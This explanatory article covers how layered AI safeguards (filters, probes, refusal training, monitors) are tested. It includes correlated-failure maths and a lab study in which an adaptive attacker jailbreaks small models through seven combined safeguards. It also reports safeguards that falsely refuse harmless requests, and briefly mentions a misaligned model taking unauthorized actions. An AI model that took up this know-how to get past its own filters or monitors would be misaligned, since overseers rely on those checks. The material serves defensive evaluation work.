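# Testing layered AI safeguards: component trials, combined trials and staged rollout

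## Safeguard pipelines and the ways they are tested

Companies that offer large AI models to the public usually combine several protections against misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatically filter its inputs and outputs, monitor how people use it, and decide who may use it. A safeguard pipeline is the arrangement of these protections around one model, so that a request and then its answer pass through them in order. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes such layering as typical among the Forum's members.

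A developer can test each safeguard separately, test the assembled pipeline, or release the system to a few people at a time and watch what happens. Testing safeguards separately is the cheapest and most common method, so it matters how much it reveals about the whole pipeline.

### Two requests on their way through

A safeguard pipeline has to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones that use most of the same words. For example, one chatbot user may want to break into a company's network and ask for working attack code, while another runs a company's network and asks how to check whether a newly published flaw affects her server.

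Account checks come first, when the developer has information about the sender but none about the request. That information includes past use, location, the pattern of earlier calls and, if the service verifies it, the sender's identity. The check can keep someone out, admit them to a restricted version, or let them in with a risk rating that can change what happens later in the pipeline. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model at the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts with a higher risk rating get a model that refuses a wider range of cyber requests. The administrator could therefore ask the same question from two accounts and get an answer on one and a refusal on the other.

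The input filter comes next. It receives the text of the request, any uploaded files and sometimes the earlier conversation. It is usually a second language model that returns a score, and the developer picks the score above which the system blocks or flags the request. A lower cutoff catches more attackers but also stops more administrators. The filter runs before the model answers, so it can assess only the wording, and the administrator's request may well score high because it mentions flaws and servers. Some developers add probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it works. Probes are fast and need little compute, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model, so upgrading the model can make existing probes less reliable without anyone noticing.

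If the request gets past the filter, the model itself may refuse. Developers train it to do this with examples of good refusals and feedback on its answers. The model can use the whole conversation and has more options than a filter: it can answer in part, ask what the information is for, or explain how to patch a flaw without supplying code that exploits it. The training shapes the model's behaviour but doesn't remove the underlying ability, so a request that gets round the refusal can still draw on everything the model can do. Too much of this training can also lead a model to refuse safe prompts, such as the administrator's question, that partly resemble harmful ones. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists excessive safety tuning as a source of risk for this reason.

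The output filter then checks the answer. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists prompts, uploads and completions (the model's answers) as material for its automated tools. Some output filters run while the model is still writing and can stop an answer partway.

Monitoring and human review come later, sometimes much later. They can draw on many conversations at once and pick up patterns that no single exchange shows. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes the usual division of labour, in which automated systems flag an account or a conversation and trained staff then assess it in context. Reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than filters do, at least for now, but they are slow, they cannot read everything, and users may not want them reading at all. They cannot take back an answer that someone has already read, but they can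 close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police.

In practice, monitoring and blocking overlap. OpenAI also runs a monitor on Astra that can halt a task in progress when the model appears to be doing something nobody authorized. In ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but through the programming interface the task stops. OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. A monitor could therefore stop the administrator's task partway through, even after it has passed the account check and both filters and the model has agreed to do it.

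### Counting the two errors

A pipeline can fail by answering a harmful request, which is a successful attack, or by not answering a harmless one, which is a false refusal whichever safeguard is responsible. The following invented figures show where each of 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests stopped in the pipeline.

| Where the request stopped | Harmful (200) | Harmless (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
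| Account check | 20 | 4 |
| Input filter | 120 | 10 |
| Model's own refusal | 45 | 8 |
| Output filter | 9 | 3 |
| Nowhere: the user got an answer | 6 | 975 |

The attack success rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%, and the false refusal rate is 25 out of 1,000, or 2.5%. Pooling them (31 errors in 1,200 requests) gives a number of little use, because far fewer than one in six real requests are harmful. If the true share were one in 10,000, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones, of which 3 would succeed, and about 25,000 harmless requests would be refused. Developers therefore have good reason to reduce the false refusal rate by even tenths of a percentage point.

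Evaluators of single filters divide errors in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a comparison of 10 guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, reports a false negative rate for harmful prompts that a filter allows and a false positive rate for benign prompts that it refuses. A filter's false negative becomes a successful attack only if the later parts of the pipeline also fail to stop it. In the table, the input filter let 60 harmful requests through, and later parts stopped 54 of them. But once any part has blocked a harmless request, such as the administrator's question, no later part can restore it, so adding another blocking part to an otherwise unchanged pipeline can raise the false refusal rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

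### Accidents and attackers

Some failures are accidents, such as when a filter misreads a question or the model gives dangerous advice to someone who asked in good faith. Others happen because a person deliberately works to get a forbidden answer. OpenAI makes a related distinction for Astra between malicious users and a misaligned model that takes unauthorized actions with no malicious user present. The second case belongs with accidents here, although the word fits it awkwardly, because no outsider is looking for a weakness in the safeguards.

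Accidents and attacks call for different evidence. Ordinary use is a reasonable sample of accidents, so if 10,000 representative conversations produce two, the next 10,000 will probably produce a similar number. Attackers choose their requests, and an adaptive attacker bases each request on the response to the last, so the rate of successful attacks depends on effort as much as on the safeguard. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and that figure would be lower if the defence recognised every variant of an attack and higher if the attacker learned along the way. One set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for the model, allows for this by passing the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number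 of attempts.

Scores on a hard test set do not show how often ordinary users will meet a failure. OpenAI, for example, built some of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. A month with few failures among ordinary users is also weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

### Component trials, combined trials and staged rollout

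A component trial tests one safeguard with the others absent or held fixed. The developer's own staff mostly run it, often with an automated attacker or a stored set of prompts in place of live users, and nobody outside is exposed to harm. For example, the Astra system card describes jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusal training) that OpenAI ran on the model without the classifiers that surround it in production. OpenAI states that these tests measure only one layer. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the model's own refusals improved, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining 8.5% would also have got past the filters.

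In a combined trial, testers face the whole pipeline in the fixed configuration that the developer will deploy. Participants may include an internal safety team, outside red-teamers (specialists hired to attack the system), academics with special access, or members of the public paid a bounty for each flaw they report. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, so that the resulting estimate errs on the side of caution. Exposure stays low as long as the testers are trustworthy and keep what they extract to themselves.

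Testing "the whole pipeline" is difficult partly because one model may have several pipelines. Its safeguards can differ between platforms and levels of access, so *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, asks developers to report on each major configuration separately. GovAI also observes that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, with gaps that include access controls at the start of the pipeline and monitoring after release at the end.

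A staged rollout puts the system into real use, first with a small or tightly restricted group and then with larger or less restricted ones. Before each expansion, the developer decides whether to proceed, based on written conditions called stage gates. The developer controls who gets access and which version they use, but users have their own purposes and choose what to ask. If engineers adjust a filter between two stages, any change in the results could come from the adjustment, the new users or both. A rollout can also cause real harm to users, or to third parties who never agreed to take part.

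A staged rollout can limit the damage from vulnerabilities. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a gradual release that begins with selected organisations on a hosted service, where the provider can update or withdraw every copy of the system with little disruption. This leaves more time to find vulnerabilities, and one found at this stage may do less harm than it would in a wider release of a more capable version. The Frontier Model Forum outlines a typical sequence that starts with research partners under strict monitoring, then expands to verified commercial customers, then to researchers with credentials, and eventually to the public.

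### Why developers test both ways

The Frontier Model Forum's report of June 30, 2025 gives separate reasons for testing safeguards individually and together. Individual tests show which part has a weakness, find it earlier, and allow a targeted repair. A team can test an input filter long before the model behind it is finished, and if the filter's score drops, the team only has to examine the filter. Combined tests show more clearly how the safeguards behave under realistic conditions, and can reveal vulnerabilities that emerge when parts that work correctly in isolation are used together.

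Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Suppose an output filter checks only complete answers, while the chat window displays answers word by word as the model writes them. Both work as designed, but together they let the user read most of a harmful answer before the filter has checked it. Combined components can also cause refusals of harmless requests. Suppose an input filter attaches a note of caution to borderline questions instead of blocking them, and developers have trained the model to be careful when it receives such a note. A user with a harmless question can then get a refusal that neither the filter nor the model would have produced alone.

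Engineers can also look for such faults on paper. Gipiškis and colleagues describe system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts map a system's controls and treat interactions between components as possible causes of harm in their own right. The Frontier Model Forum thinks the method may be valuable for AI safeguards but says it is not yet common practice.

The Forum was describing what its members do or might do, and it bases its case for combined testing more on engineering sense than on measurement. Neither the Forum nor the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards itself, settles how far component tests and combined tests can substitute for each other. The Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists red-teaming of "either all safeguards combined or individual components" among the kinds of evidence a developer might gather. It adds that developers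 should reassess their safeguards regularly, since new jailbreaks can weaken a defence that was adequate at release.

Before trusting a the whole pipeline, a developer must know more than each part's score. The developer must also know whether the parts tend to miss the same requests (correlated failure), whether one part changes what the next one receives or how it behaves, whether the pipeline under test is the one that users will meet, and how many tries an attacker gets. Even a part's own score can mislead. Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that every monitor in the study caught requests the model refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests it answered. Catching a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm, but it raises the monitor's score as much as any other catch.

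## When component results predict the whole pipeline

Suppose a developer tests two filters separately on the same 1,000 harmful requests. The first misses 100 of them (10%) and the second misses 50 (5%). A composition estimate is a prediction for the whole pipeline calculated from component trials. The obvious one here is the product of the two miss rates, 0.5%, so about five of the 1,000 requests should get past both filters.

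Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review systems that run several different programs for the same task, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor. They reject multiplying the programs' failure rates to estimate how often all of them fail together, even when the programs were written by teams that never spoke to each other. Multiplying would greatly reduce the testing needed. They calculate that showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. By the same arithmetic, a claim of one failure in a million needs about 4.6 million trials. If a developer could multiply the rates of two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000, fewer than 10,000 trials would seem to support that claim.

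### The joint miss rate

Multiplication is correct only if the filters miss requests independently, so that a miss by the first doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second. The general formula takes a few steps. Let A be 1 when the first filter misses a request and 0 when it catches it, and let B be the same for the second filter. The product A × B is 1 only when both miss, so its average over all requests is the joint miss rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when the two misses tend to coincide and negative when they tend not to. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Putting these together gives:

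joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.065, and the result depends heavily on ρ.

| How the misses overlap | ρ | Both filters miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | −0.08 | 0 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0 | 0.5% |
| Moderately more often than chance | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Every miss by the second filter is also a miss by the first | 0.69 | 5% |

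Given only the two miss rates, the combined miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 5%. A moderate correlation of 0.3 makes it about five times the composition estimate. The correlation cannot reach 1 because the first filter misses twice as many requests as the second, so the second must catch some of the requests the first misses. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) caution in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* against comparing raw correlations between pairs of safeguards with different miss rates.

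A developer can easily find the overlap for a fixed set of requests. Both component trials used the same 1,000 requests, so the testers only need to record which requests each filter missed, not just how many, and count those that both missed.

Overlap between filters lets more attacks through, but it also reduces false refusals. If one filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and the other 3%, the pair blocks between 3% and 5%, with the lowest total when their errors fall on the same requests. A second filter that works very differently from the first may catch more attackers but also block more legitimate users. These limits assume that the filters do not affect each other or the model behind them.

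### Correlation from shared difficulty

Two filters can have correlated misses even if they share no code, training data or supplier, simply because some requests are harder to judge than others.

In the NASA paper *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved a version of this for systems in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. They defined θ(x), which later writers call the difficulty of input x, as the proportion of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on x. If two programs are drawn independently from that population, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input that ever occurs is equally difficult, so independently written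 programs will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same arithmetic applies to filters. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and 10% are hard. Suppose also that each of two filters misses 1% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones, and that their misses are independent within each group.

- Each filter alone misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%.
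- Multiplying those totals predicts that both miss 0.35%.
- In fact both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times as many.

Hard requests are 10% of all requests but 85% of those the first filter misses. The second filter therefore misses 43% of the requests that get past the first, compared with 5.9% of all requests. The error from multiplying the filters' miss rates grows as the developer adds layers. With a third filter of the same kind, all three miss 1.25% of requests, but multiplication gives 0.02%, about 60 times too low.

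Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern. They had no measurements of difficulty, so they used an invented spread that they considered plausible. If versions of the program failed independently, five would be enough to bring the chance of system failure below one in a billion. In their model, 17 were needed, though a different spread of difficulty would change that number.

They also doubted that a single correlation figure could describe the problem, and the two-filter example supports them. Across all requests, the correlation between the filters' misses is about 0.39, and both filters miss 2.5% of requests. Among hard requests alone, the correlation is zero, but both miss 25%. A test set of only hard requests would therefore show independent filters, even though they fail together ten times as often as they do across all requests. A low correlation is not reassuring without knowing the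 miss rates and the mix of requests behind it.

The model describes an average over all the programs that might have been written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual, because engineers can rarely estimate the numbers it needs. The model gives a good reason to expect correlated failure, but developers cannot use it to determine how much to expect.

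Safeguards built in different ways may tend to miss different requests. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, giving each method of development its own difficulty function. The extra term in the joint failure rate becomes the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative. Suppose the hard 10% of requests consists of two equal groups. One filter misses 99% of the first group and 1% of everything else, and the other misses 99% of the second group and 1% of everything else. Each filter still misses 5.9% of requests overall, as before, but only about 0.1% now get past both. Two pairs of filters with identical component scores can therefore differ more than twentyfold in the share of requests that both filters miss.

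This is the best theoretical argument for combining different kinds of safeguards, such as a text filter and a probe. But safeguards that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Littlewood and colleagues expected the difficulty functions of two methods to usually differ somewhat but still be positively correlated, and they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

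### Pipelines that change the request, and attackers who choose it

The joint-miss formula applies to two safeguards that judge the same input. In a pipeline, each safeguard receives what the earlier ones let through, sometimes in altered form. The attack success rate is then the product of conditional miss rates, where each safeguard's rate is measured on the inputs that reach it. In the earlier invented table of 200 harmful requests, 180 got past the account check, 60 of those got past the input filter, the model answered 15 of those, and the output filter missed 6 of the answers. Multiplying 180/200, 60/180, 15/60 and 6/15 gives 3%, which matches the 6 successes in 200 requests.

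This product is exact regardless of any correlations, but a component trial does not measure its terms. The output filter in the table caught nine of the 15 answers that reached it, or 60%. In a component trial with dangerous answers of every kind, the same filter might have caught 95%, because most of the answers would have been more obvious than those 15.

Some safeguards also change their input. Of the seven that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, one adds an instruction to the model's context, and another sends the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote among the answers. Any safeguard that runs afterwards receives input that was not in its own component trial. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system that needs its own test. These interactions can also push false refusals above the 5% limit in the earlier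 example, because the model may refuse a harmless request that no single safeguard would have stopped.

The averages so far, like the reliability models they come from, assume a fixed mix of requests, but an adaptive attacker can change the mix. An attacker searches for requests that both filters miss, whereas nothing in a nuclear plant searches for the combination of temperatures that both protection programs mishandle. An attacker who has learned to send only hard requests gets past the two similar filters 25% of the time, not 2.5%. The same strategy succeeds against the complementary pair only about 1% of the time, which is much better, but 1% per attempt is still little protection against someone who keeps trying.

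Several safeguards together can also be harder to beat than you would expect from their separate scores. A change that gets a request past one filter may make it easier for another to catch, so very few requests may pass both. It is therefore hard to predict whether the separate scores overstate or understate the pipeline's security without attacking the whole pipeline.

### Three quantities that sound alike

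Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things researchers may mean when they say that two safeguards "fail together". They admit that an earlier version of their paper confused two of these. They use "behaviour" to mean one specific kind of harmful help, which an attacker may obtain with many differently worded prompts.

| Quantity | How testers measure it | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
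| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and compare the behaviours obtained | Can an attacker get the same harmful help past each safeguard? |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Give both safeguards the same prompts | Do they miss the same input? |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attack the complete pipeline | How often does an attacker succeed against the system as deployed? |

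The joint-miss formula uses the middle quantity, but developers are more likely to have data for the top one, because a serious test of a single safeguard lets the attacker adapt to it. Each safeguard is therefore tested on different prompts.

Suppose an attacker wants one behaviour and faces two filters. Separate searches find one prompt that gets the behaviour past the first filter and a different prompt that gets it past the second. Co-vulnerability is high because the behaviour can get past each filter. But if each filter blocks the prompt that passed the other, neither prompt produces a joint failure. The whole pipeline may still be vulnerable. If no prompt gets the behaviour past both filters, the pipeline will block it. But such a prompt may exist, and the separate searches may have missed it because each had to get past only one filter. An attack on the whole pipeline may find it.

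A low co-vulnerability figure can also mislead, because Alotaibi and Ahmed express it as a correlation across behaviours. If separate attacks beat each filter on 95 of 100 behaviours, and the five exceptions differ between filters, the correlation is slightly negative. But an attacker can still beat each filter on the same 90 behaviours, and the filters may well miss many of the same prompts.

How often safeguards fail together on a stored set of prompts does not determine how the whole pipeline will perform, because attackers will write new prompts for the pipeline and each safeguard may alter what the next one receives. A developer also cannot infer each safeguard's contribution from the pipeline's result. An attack success rate near zero could come from several safeguards that cover each other's gaps, or from one strong safeguard and others that do nothing. The developer would want to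 know which, especially before replacing a safeguard that might be the strong one.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the estimate built from separate attacks was too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They used two older, small models, so the size of that error may differ in current commercial systems. The distinction between the quantities still applies to those systems, because it depends only on who chooses the prompts and which safeguards receive them.

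### What a correlated layer still adds

Layering still helps, because a second safeguard lowers the miss rate by p₁ × (1 − the chance that the second also misses what the first missed). Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that this reduction is positive whenever the second safeguard catches anything that the first lets through. With the opening figures and a correlation of 0.3, the second filter cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2.5%. That is higher than the 0.5% the developer expected, but the filter still stops three-quarters of the requests that got past the first one.

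Redundancy has also helped in software engineering when the assumption of independence failed. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1980s in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but groups of three that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. That average was a good reason to try redundancy, but some groups did worse than some single versions, so it was a poor basis for trusting any particular group.

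Component trials can also set an upper limit on the whole pipeline's miss rate. If two blocking safeguards judge the same requests and neither changes what the other receives, the pair cannot miss more than the better safeguard misses alone. In the opening example, this limits the joint miss rate to 5%. This limit is much weaker than the 0.5% figure, but it requires no assumption about correlation. It applies only to the tested requests, so an attacker who finds better ones can still push the miss rate above 5%.

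### When formal composition works

A developer can claim more if each component has a precise specification of what it requires from the rest of the system and what it does when those requirements are met, and if someone checks that they are met. For example, an output filter might catch 99% of a certain class of dangerous answers if it receives the complete answer, in English, before the user sees any of it. The chat window described earlier violates that condition because it displays answers word by word. An engineer could find this fault by comparing the specifications of the filter and the chat window, without running any attacks.

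Rules that hold for every input are the easiest to combine. If the system sends every answer through the filter and never displays a blocked one, no blocked answer reaches a user, whatever the prompt. This removes one way for the pipeline to fail, but it does not show that the filter blocks the right answers.

Predicting the pipeline's miss rate requires more than each component's overall miss rate. In the example with easy and hard requests, a developer who tested the two groups separately could multiply the miss rates within each group, weight the results by group size, and get the correct 2.5%. Software testers divide inputs into classes in a similar way. The developer must sort requests by difficulty, show that misses are independent within each class, and know how common each class is in real use. An attacker can change that mix by sending more hard requests. If the attacker is free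 to search for prompts that get through, the developer would need a guarantee for every possible prompt, which a miss rate on a test set does not provide.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) presents the Composable Assurance Framework, a general system for combining safety evidence. Each machine-readable record in the framework links one safety claim to one component. It contains the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. One set of rules updates a claim when a component changes, another combines claims about parallel components, and a third makes one claim depend on others. An automatic check then compares the results with the developer's safety policy and can block a release.

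As a way of keeping records, this meets part of the standard. The assumptions behind a test fit naturally in the context field. Each record also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the component, so an old version's score can't be applied to a new version of a model unnoticed. When one component changes, the system rechecks everything that depends on it, which would be especially useful for probes because they often need retraining.

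The rules that combine scores are less convincing, though one of them works well in a simple case. If a chatbot's library has 8,000 documents with 95% factual accuracy and the developer adds 2,000 with 80%, a weighted average gives 92% for the merged library. This is correct because the accuracy of a collection is the average over its contents. But the chatbot's answers may not be 92% accurate, since users may ask mostly about the newer documents.

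Another rule concerns two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6, and calls this conservative. Whether 0.6 is conservative depends on how the votes combine. Suppose each score is the share of the same test cases that the model handles correctly. If only one model must be correct, the pair handles at least 80% of cases, so 0.6 is conservative. If both must be correct, the pair handles between 40% and 60%, so 0.6 is the best possible result. A majority vote among three models that each score 0.6 can score as low as 0.4, depending on how their errors overlap. If the scores came from separate attacks on each model, they do not describe a shared set of cases, and the calculation has no clear meaning for an attack on the pair.

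The rule for dependent claims also has a gap. In Zhao's example, the claim that a chatbot is "truthful" requires certified data and a retrieval system that finds the right documents. The sample release policy appears to treat these conditions as sufficient, but a language model can still misreport a correctly retrieved document. The context field could in principle record each component's assumptions about adjacent components, but none of the worked rules compares the contexts of the claims it combines. Zhao illustrates the framework with one chatbot and does not test whether its components fail independently or how it performs against an adaptive attacker.

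The most dependable check in that illustration is monitoring after release, which needs no composition rule. A monitoring service samples the chatbot's live answers and finds that the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. Under the policy, the rate must stay below 3%, and a rate above 4% triggers a rollback to the previous version. Because the monitor measures the assembled system's errors directly, it can detect this failure even if every component record still looks satisfactory.

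## Laboratory comparisons of components and assembled pipelines

To measure the error in a composition estimate, researchers have to attack the same safeguards separately and then together. Alotaibi and Ahmed did both, using 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark and an automated attacker that was told which safeguards were in place and adapted its prompts to them. They mainly tested Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and repeated the work on another, Llama-2-7B. They ran each attack three times from different random starting points, so each Vicuna attack success rate below is based on 300 attempts unless stated otherwise.

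### Seven safeguards, attacked separately and together

Two of the seven safeguards check the request for unusual text. One is a likelihood filter, which uses a language model to spot improbable wording, and the other is a simpler statistical check for odd tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). Two more are probes, one reading an early layer of the model and one a middle layer. A guard model with 8 billion parameters classifies both requests and answers. The last two are the added instruction, which encourages refusal, and the vote over altered copies of the request (the perturbation vote). Both were described in the previous section, and they change how the model responds instead of blocking anything themselves.

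With no safeguards, the attack succeeded on 74% of behaviours. The guard model alone cut this to 3% and the perturbation vote alone cut it to 65%, while the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Because the guard accounted for nearly all of the reduction, Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six without it, along with four pairs. Their composition estimate counts a behaviour as vulnerable only if the separate attacks beat every safeguard on it.

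| Pipeline | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter + token check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe + refusal instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token check + perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time against the six-part pipeline, compared with 64.7% against its best single component. The estimate for the pipeline was 47.3%, so combining the parts produced less than half of the expected improvement. Multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have given a far less accurate estimate of about 14%.

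None of the four pairs of safeguards outperformed its stronger member. This is weak evidence against layering, because the pairs had little protection to combine. Three consisted entirely of safeguards that had made no measurable difference alone, and none included the guard.

### How much of the gap is luck

The assembled pipelines did worse than predicted in all 15 comparisons where a difference was possible (five pipelines, three runs each), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less certain. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to interactions between safeguards, but their data suggest a simpler explanation for the pairs.

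Their attack depends partly on luck. Two runs against the undefended model succeed on somewhat different behaviours, and the results have a correlation of about 0.62. With a success rate of 74% and that correlation, the joint-miss formula from the previous section gives the share of behaviours on which both runs succeed:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

The same prediction method, applied to two attacks on a model with no safeguards, would therefore suggest seven percentage points of protection. The gaps for the four pairs ranged from 6.7 to 8.7 points. The likelihood filter and the token check also seem unlikely to have interacted, because in a separate test on 800 attack prompts the filter blocked none and the token check blocked seven.

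Luck could explain much of the 10-point gap for the six-part pipeline too, since a behaviour drops out of the estimate if any one of the six attacks fails on it by chance. But that pipeline contains both safeguards that change how the model responds, so interaction between them may have contributed. The estimate is too optimistic in either case. To find out why, a developer could compare repeat attacks on the undefended model in the same way, which would show how large a gap luck alone produces.

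### Harmless requests that no safeguard refused alone

The evidence for interaction is much stronger on harmless requests, because no attacker is searching for prompts and so luck in that search can't affect the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful behaviours. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, at least one safeguard refused 60 of the prompts. If the safeguards did not interact, the pipeline would have refused only those 60. It refused 83, the same 60 plus 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

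The refusal instruction and the perturbation vote could produce such a result together. Take the network administrator's question about a newly published flaw. With only the instruction, the model receives a clear question and may well answer it. With only the perturbation vote, the model receives copies with some characters changed but no instruction to be careful, and it may answer most of those too. With both, it receives garbled copies of a question about server flaws and an instruction that encourages refusal. If it refuses most of the copies, the vote returns a refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the result to this kind of interaction, but none of their four pairs combined these two safeguards, so the details here are a plausible guess.

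The interaction also cancelled the benefit of overlap between the safeguards' refusals. If the seven safeguards had refused prompts independently, they would have refused about 81 between them. Because they tended to refuse the same prompts, the expected total was 60, but the assembled pipeline refused 83. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it refused 398 (99.5%), compared with a predicted 90%.

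On these figures, the guard alone was a better choice than the full pipeline against this attacker. The guard let 3% of attacks through and wrongly refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards lowered attack success to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than tripled false refusals. Without the guard, those six did worse still, letting 57% of attacks through and wrongly refusing 82% of the harmless prompts.

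### Do the safeguards share blind spots?

A developer might hope to use such tests to learn which safeguards fail together and avoid pairing them. Across the 15 pairs that exclude the guard, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the separate attacks tended to obtain the same behaviours, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Without a control, these correlations would look like good evidence of shared blind spots.

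The repeat runs on the undefended model, which serve as the control, correlate at 0.62 even though there is no safeguard whose blind spots could explain it. Only five of the 15 pairs exceed that level, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the 0.62 differ by up to 0.094, so these excesses are too small to be meaningful.

Most of the correlation between safeguards on Vicuna arises because some harmful behaviours are easy to elicit whatever safeguard is in place, and others are hard. After adjusting for how often attacks elicited each behaviour from the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, the same adjustment reduced it by only 34%. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of shared difficulty in independently written programs.

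Errors in grading can also create false correlations. A language model graded each answer as harmful help or not, and when it graded the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the majority of five verdicts and gave identical answers the same label. The grader also refused to judge 240 of about 8,000 answers. A second model classified 167 of those as successful attacks, so counting every refusal as a failed attack would have made the safeguards look better than they were. One author then labelled 618 answers, mostly disputed ones, without seeing the automated verdicts. Using those labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to six percentage points per safeguard but did not change the conclusion about pairs.

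Even the control needs more than two runs, because a third can change the conclusion. On Llama-2, the first two undefended runs had a correlation of 0.50, higher than every pair of safeguards. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight of the 21 safeguard pairs exceeded.

In a further test, all seven safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so the perfect correlation between the two does not show that they detect the same attacks. A high block count can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because nearly all of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Karne found a similar pattern in safety monitors.

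### How far these results apply

Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weak model, because a test cannot show whether safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. This makes the results harder to apply to current products. A strong commercial filter is more like the guard than like the other six safeguards, and with the guard included, the predicted, measured and best-single figures were all between 1.7% and 3%. The study therefore provides the least information about pipelines with a strong filter, which are the ones developers most want to understand.

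On Llama-2, the seven-part pipeline stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts, and the model had already refused half of the matched set by itself. Only the six-part pipeline allowed a meaningful comparison. The attack succeeded on 6.3% of behaviours against that pipeline, compared with 1.3% predicted by the composition estimate and 5.3% for the best single safeguard. The estimate was again too optimistic, and this time the combined safeguards did no better than the best one alone.

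The results also depend on the cutoffs. Each filter with an adjustable cutoff was set to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. At that setting, the likelihood filter, the token check and both probes did almost nothing against the adaptive attacker on Vicuna. Stricter cutoffs might have made some of the pairs worthwhile, but they would also have increased false refusals by an amount that is hard to predict. Even at the 1% setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

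The safeguards also ran in only one order, and the ranking of single safeguards depended on the attack. The guard let through 3% of the first attack's attempts but 19% of those from a second automated attack, which used about a thirtieth of the search effort. The second attack succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard barely helped against it. The refusal instruction was useless against the first attack, which still succeeded 75% of the time, but it held the second to 7%. This comparison covered only single safeguards, so it doesn't show how the full pipeline would do against the second attack. It is still a good reason to keep a safeguard that looks redundant in one test.

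### Combinations that worked

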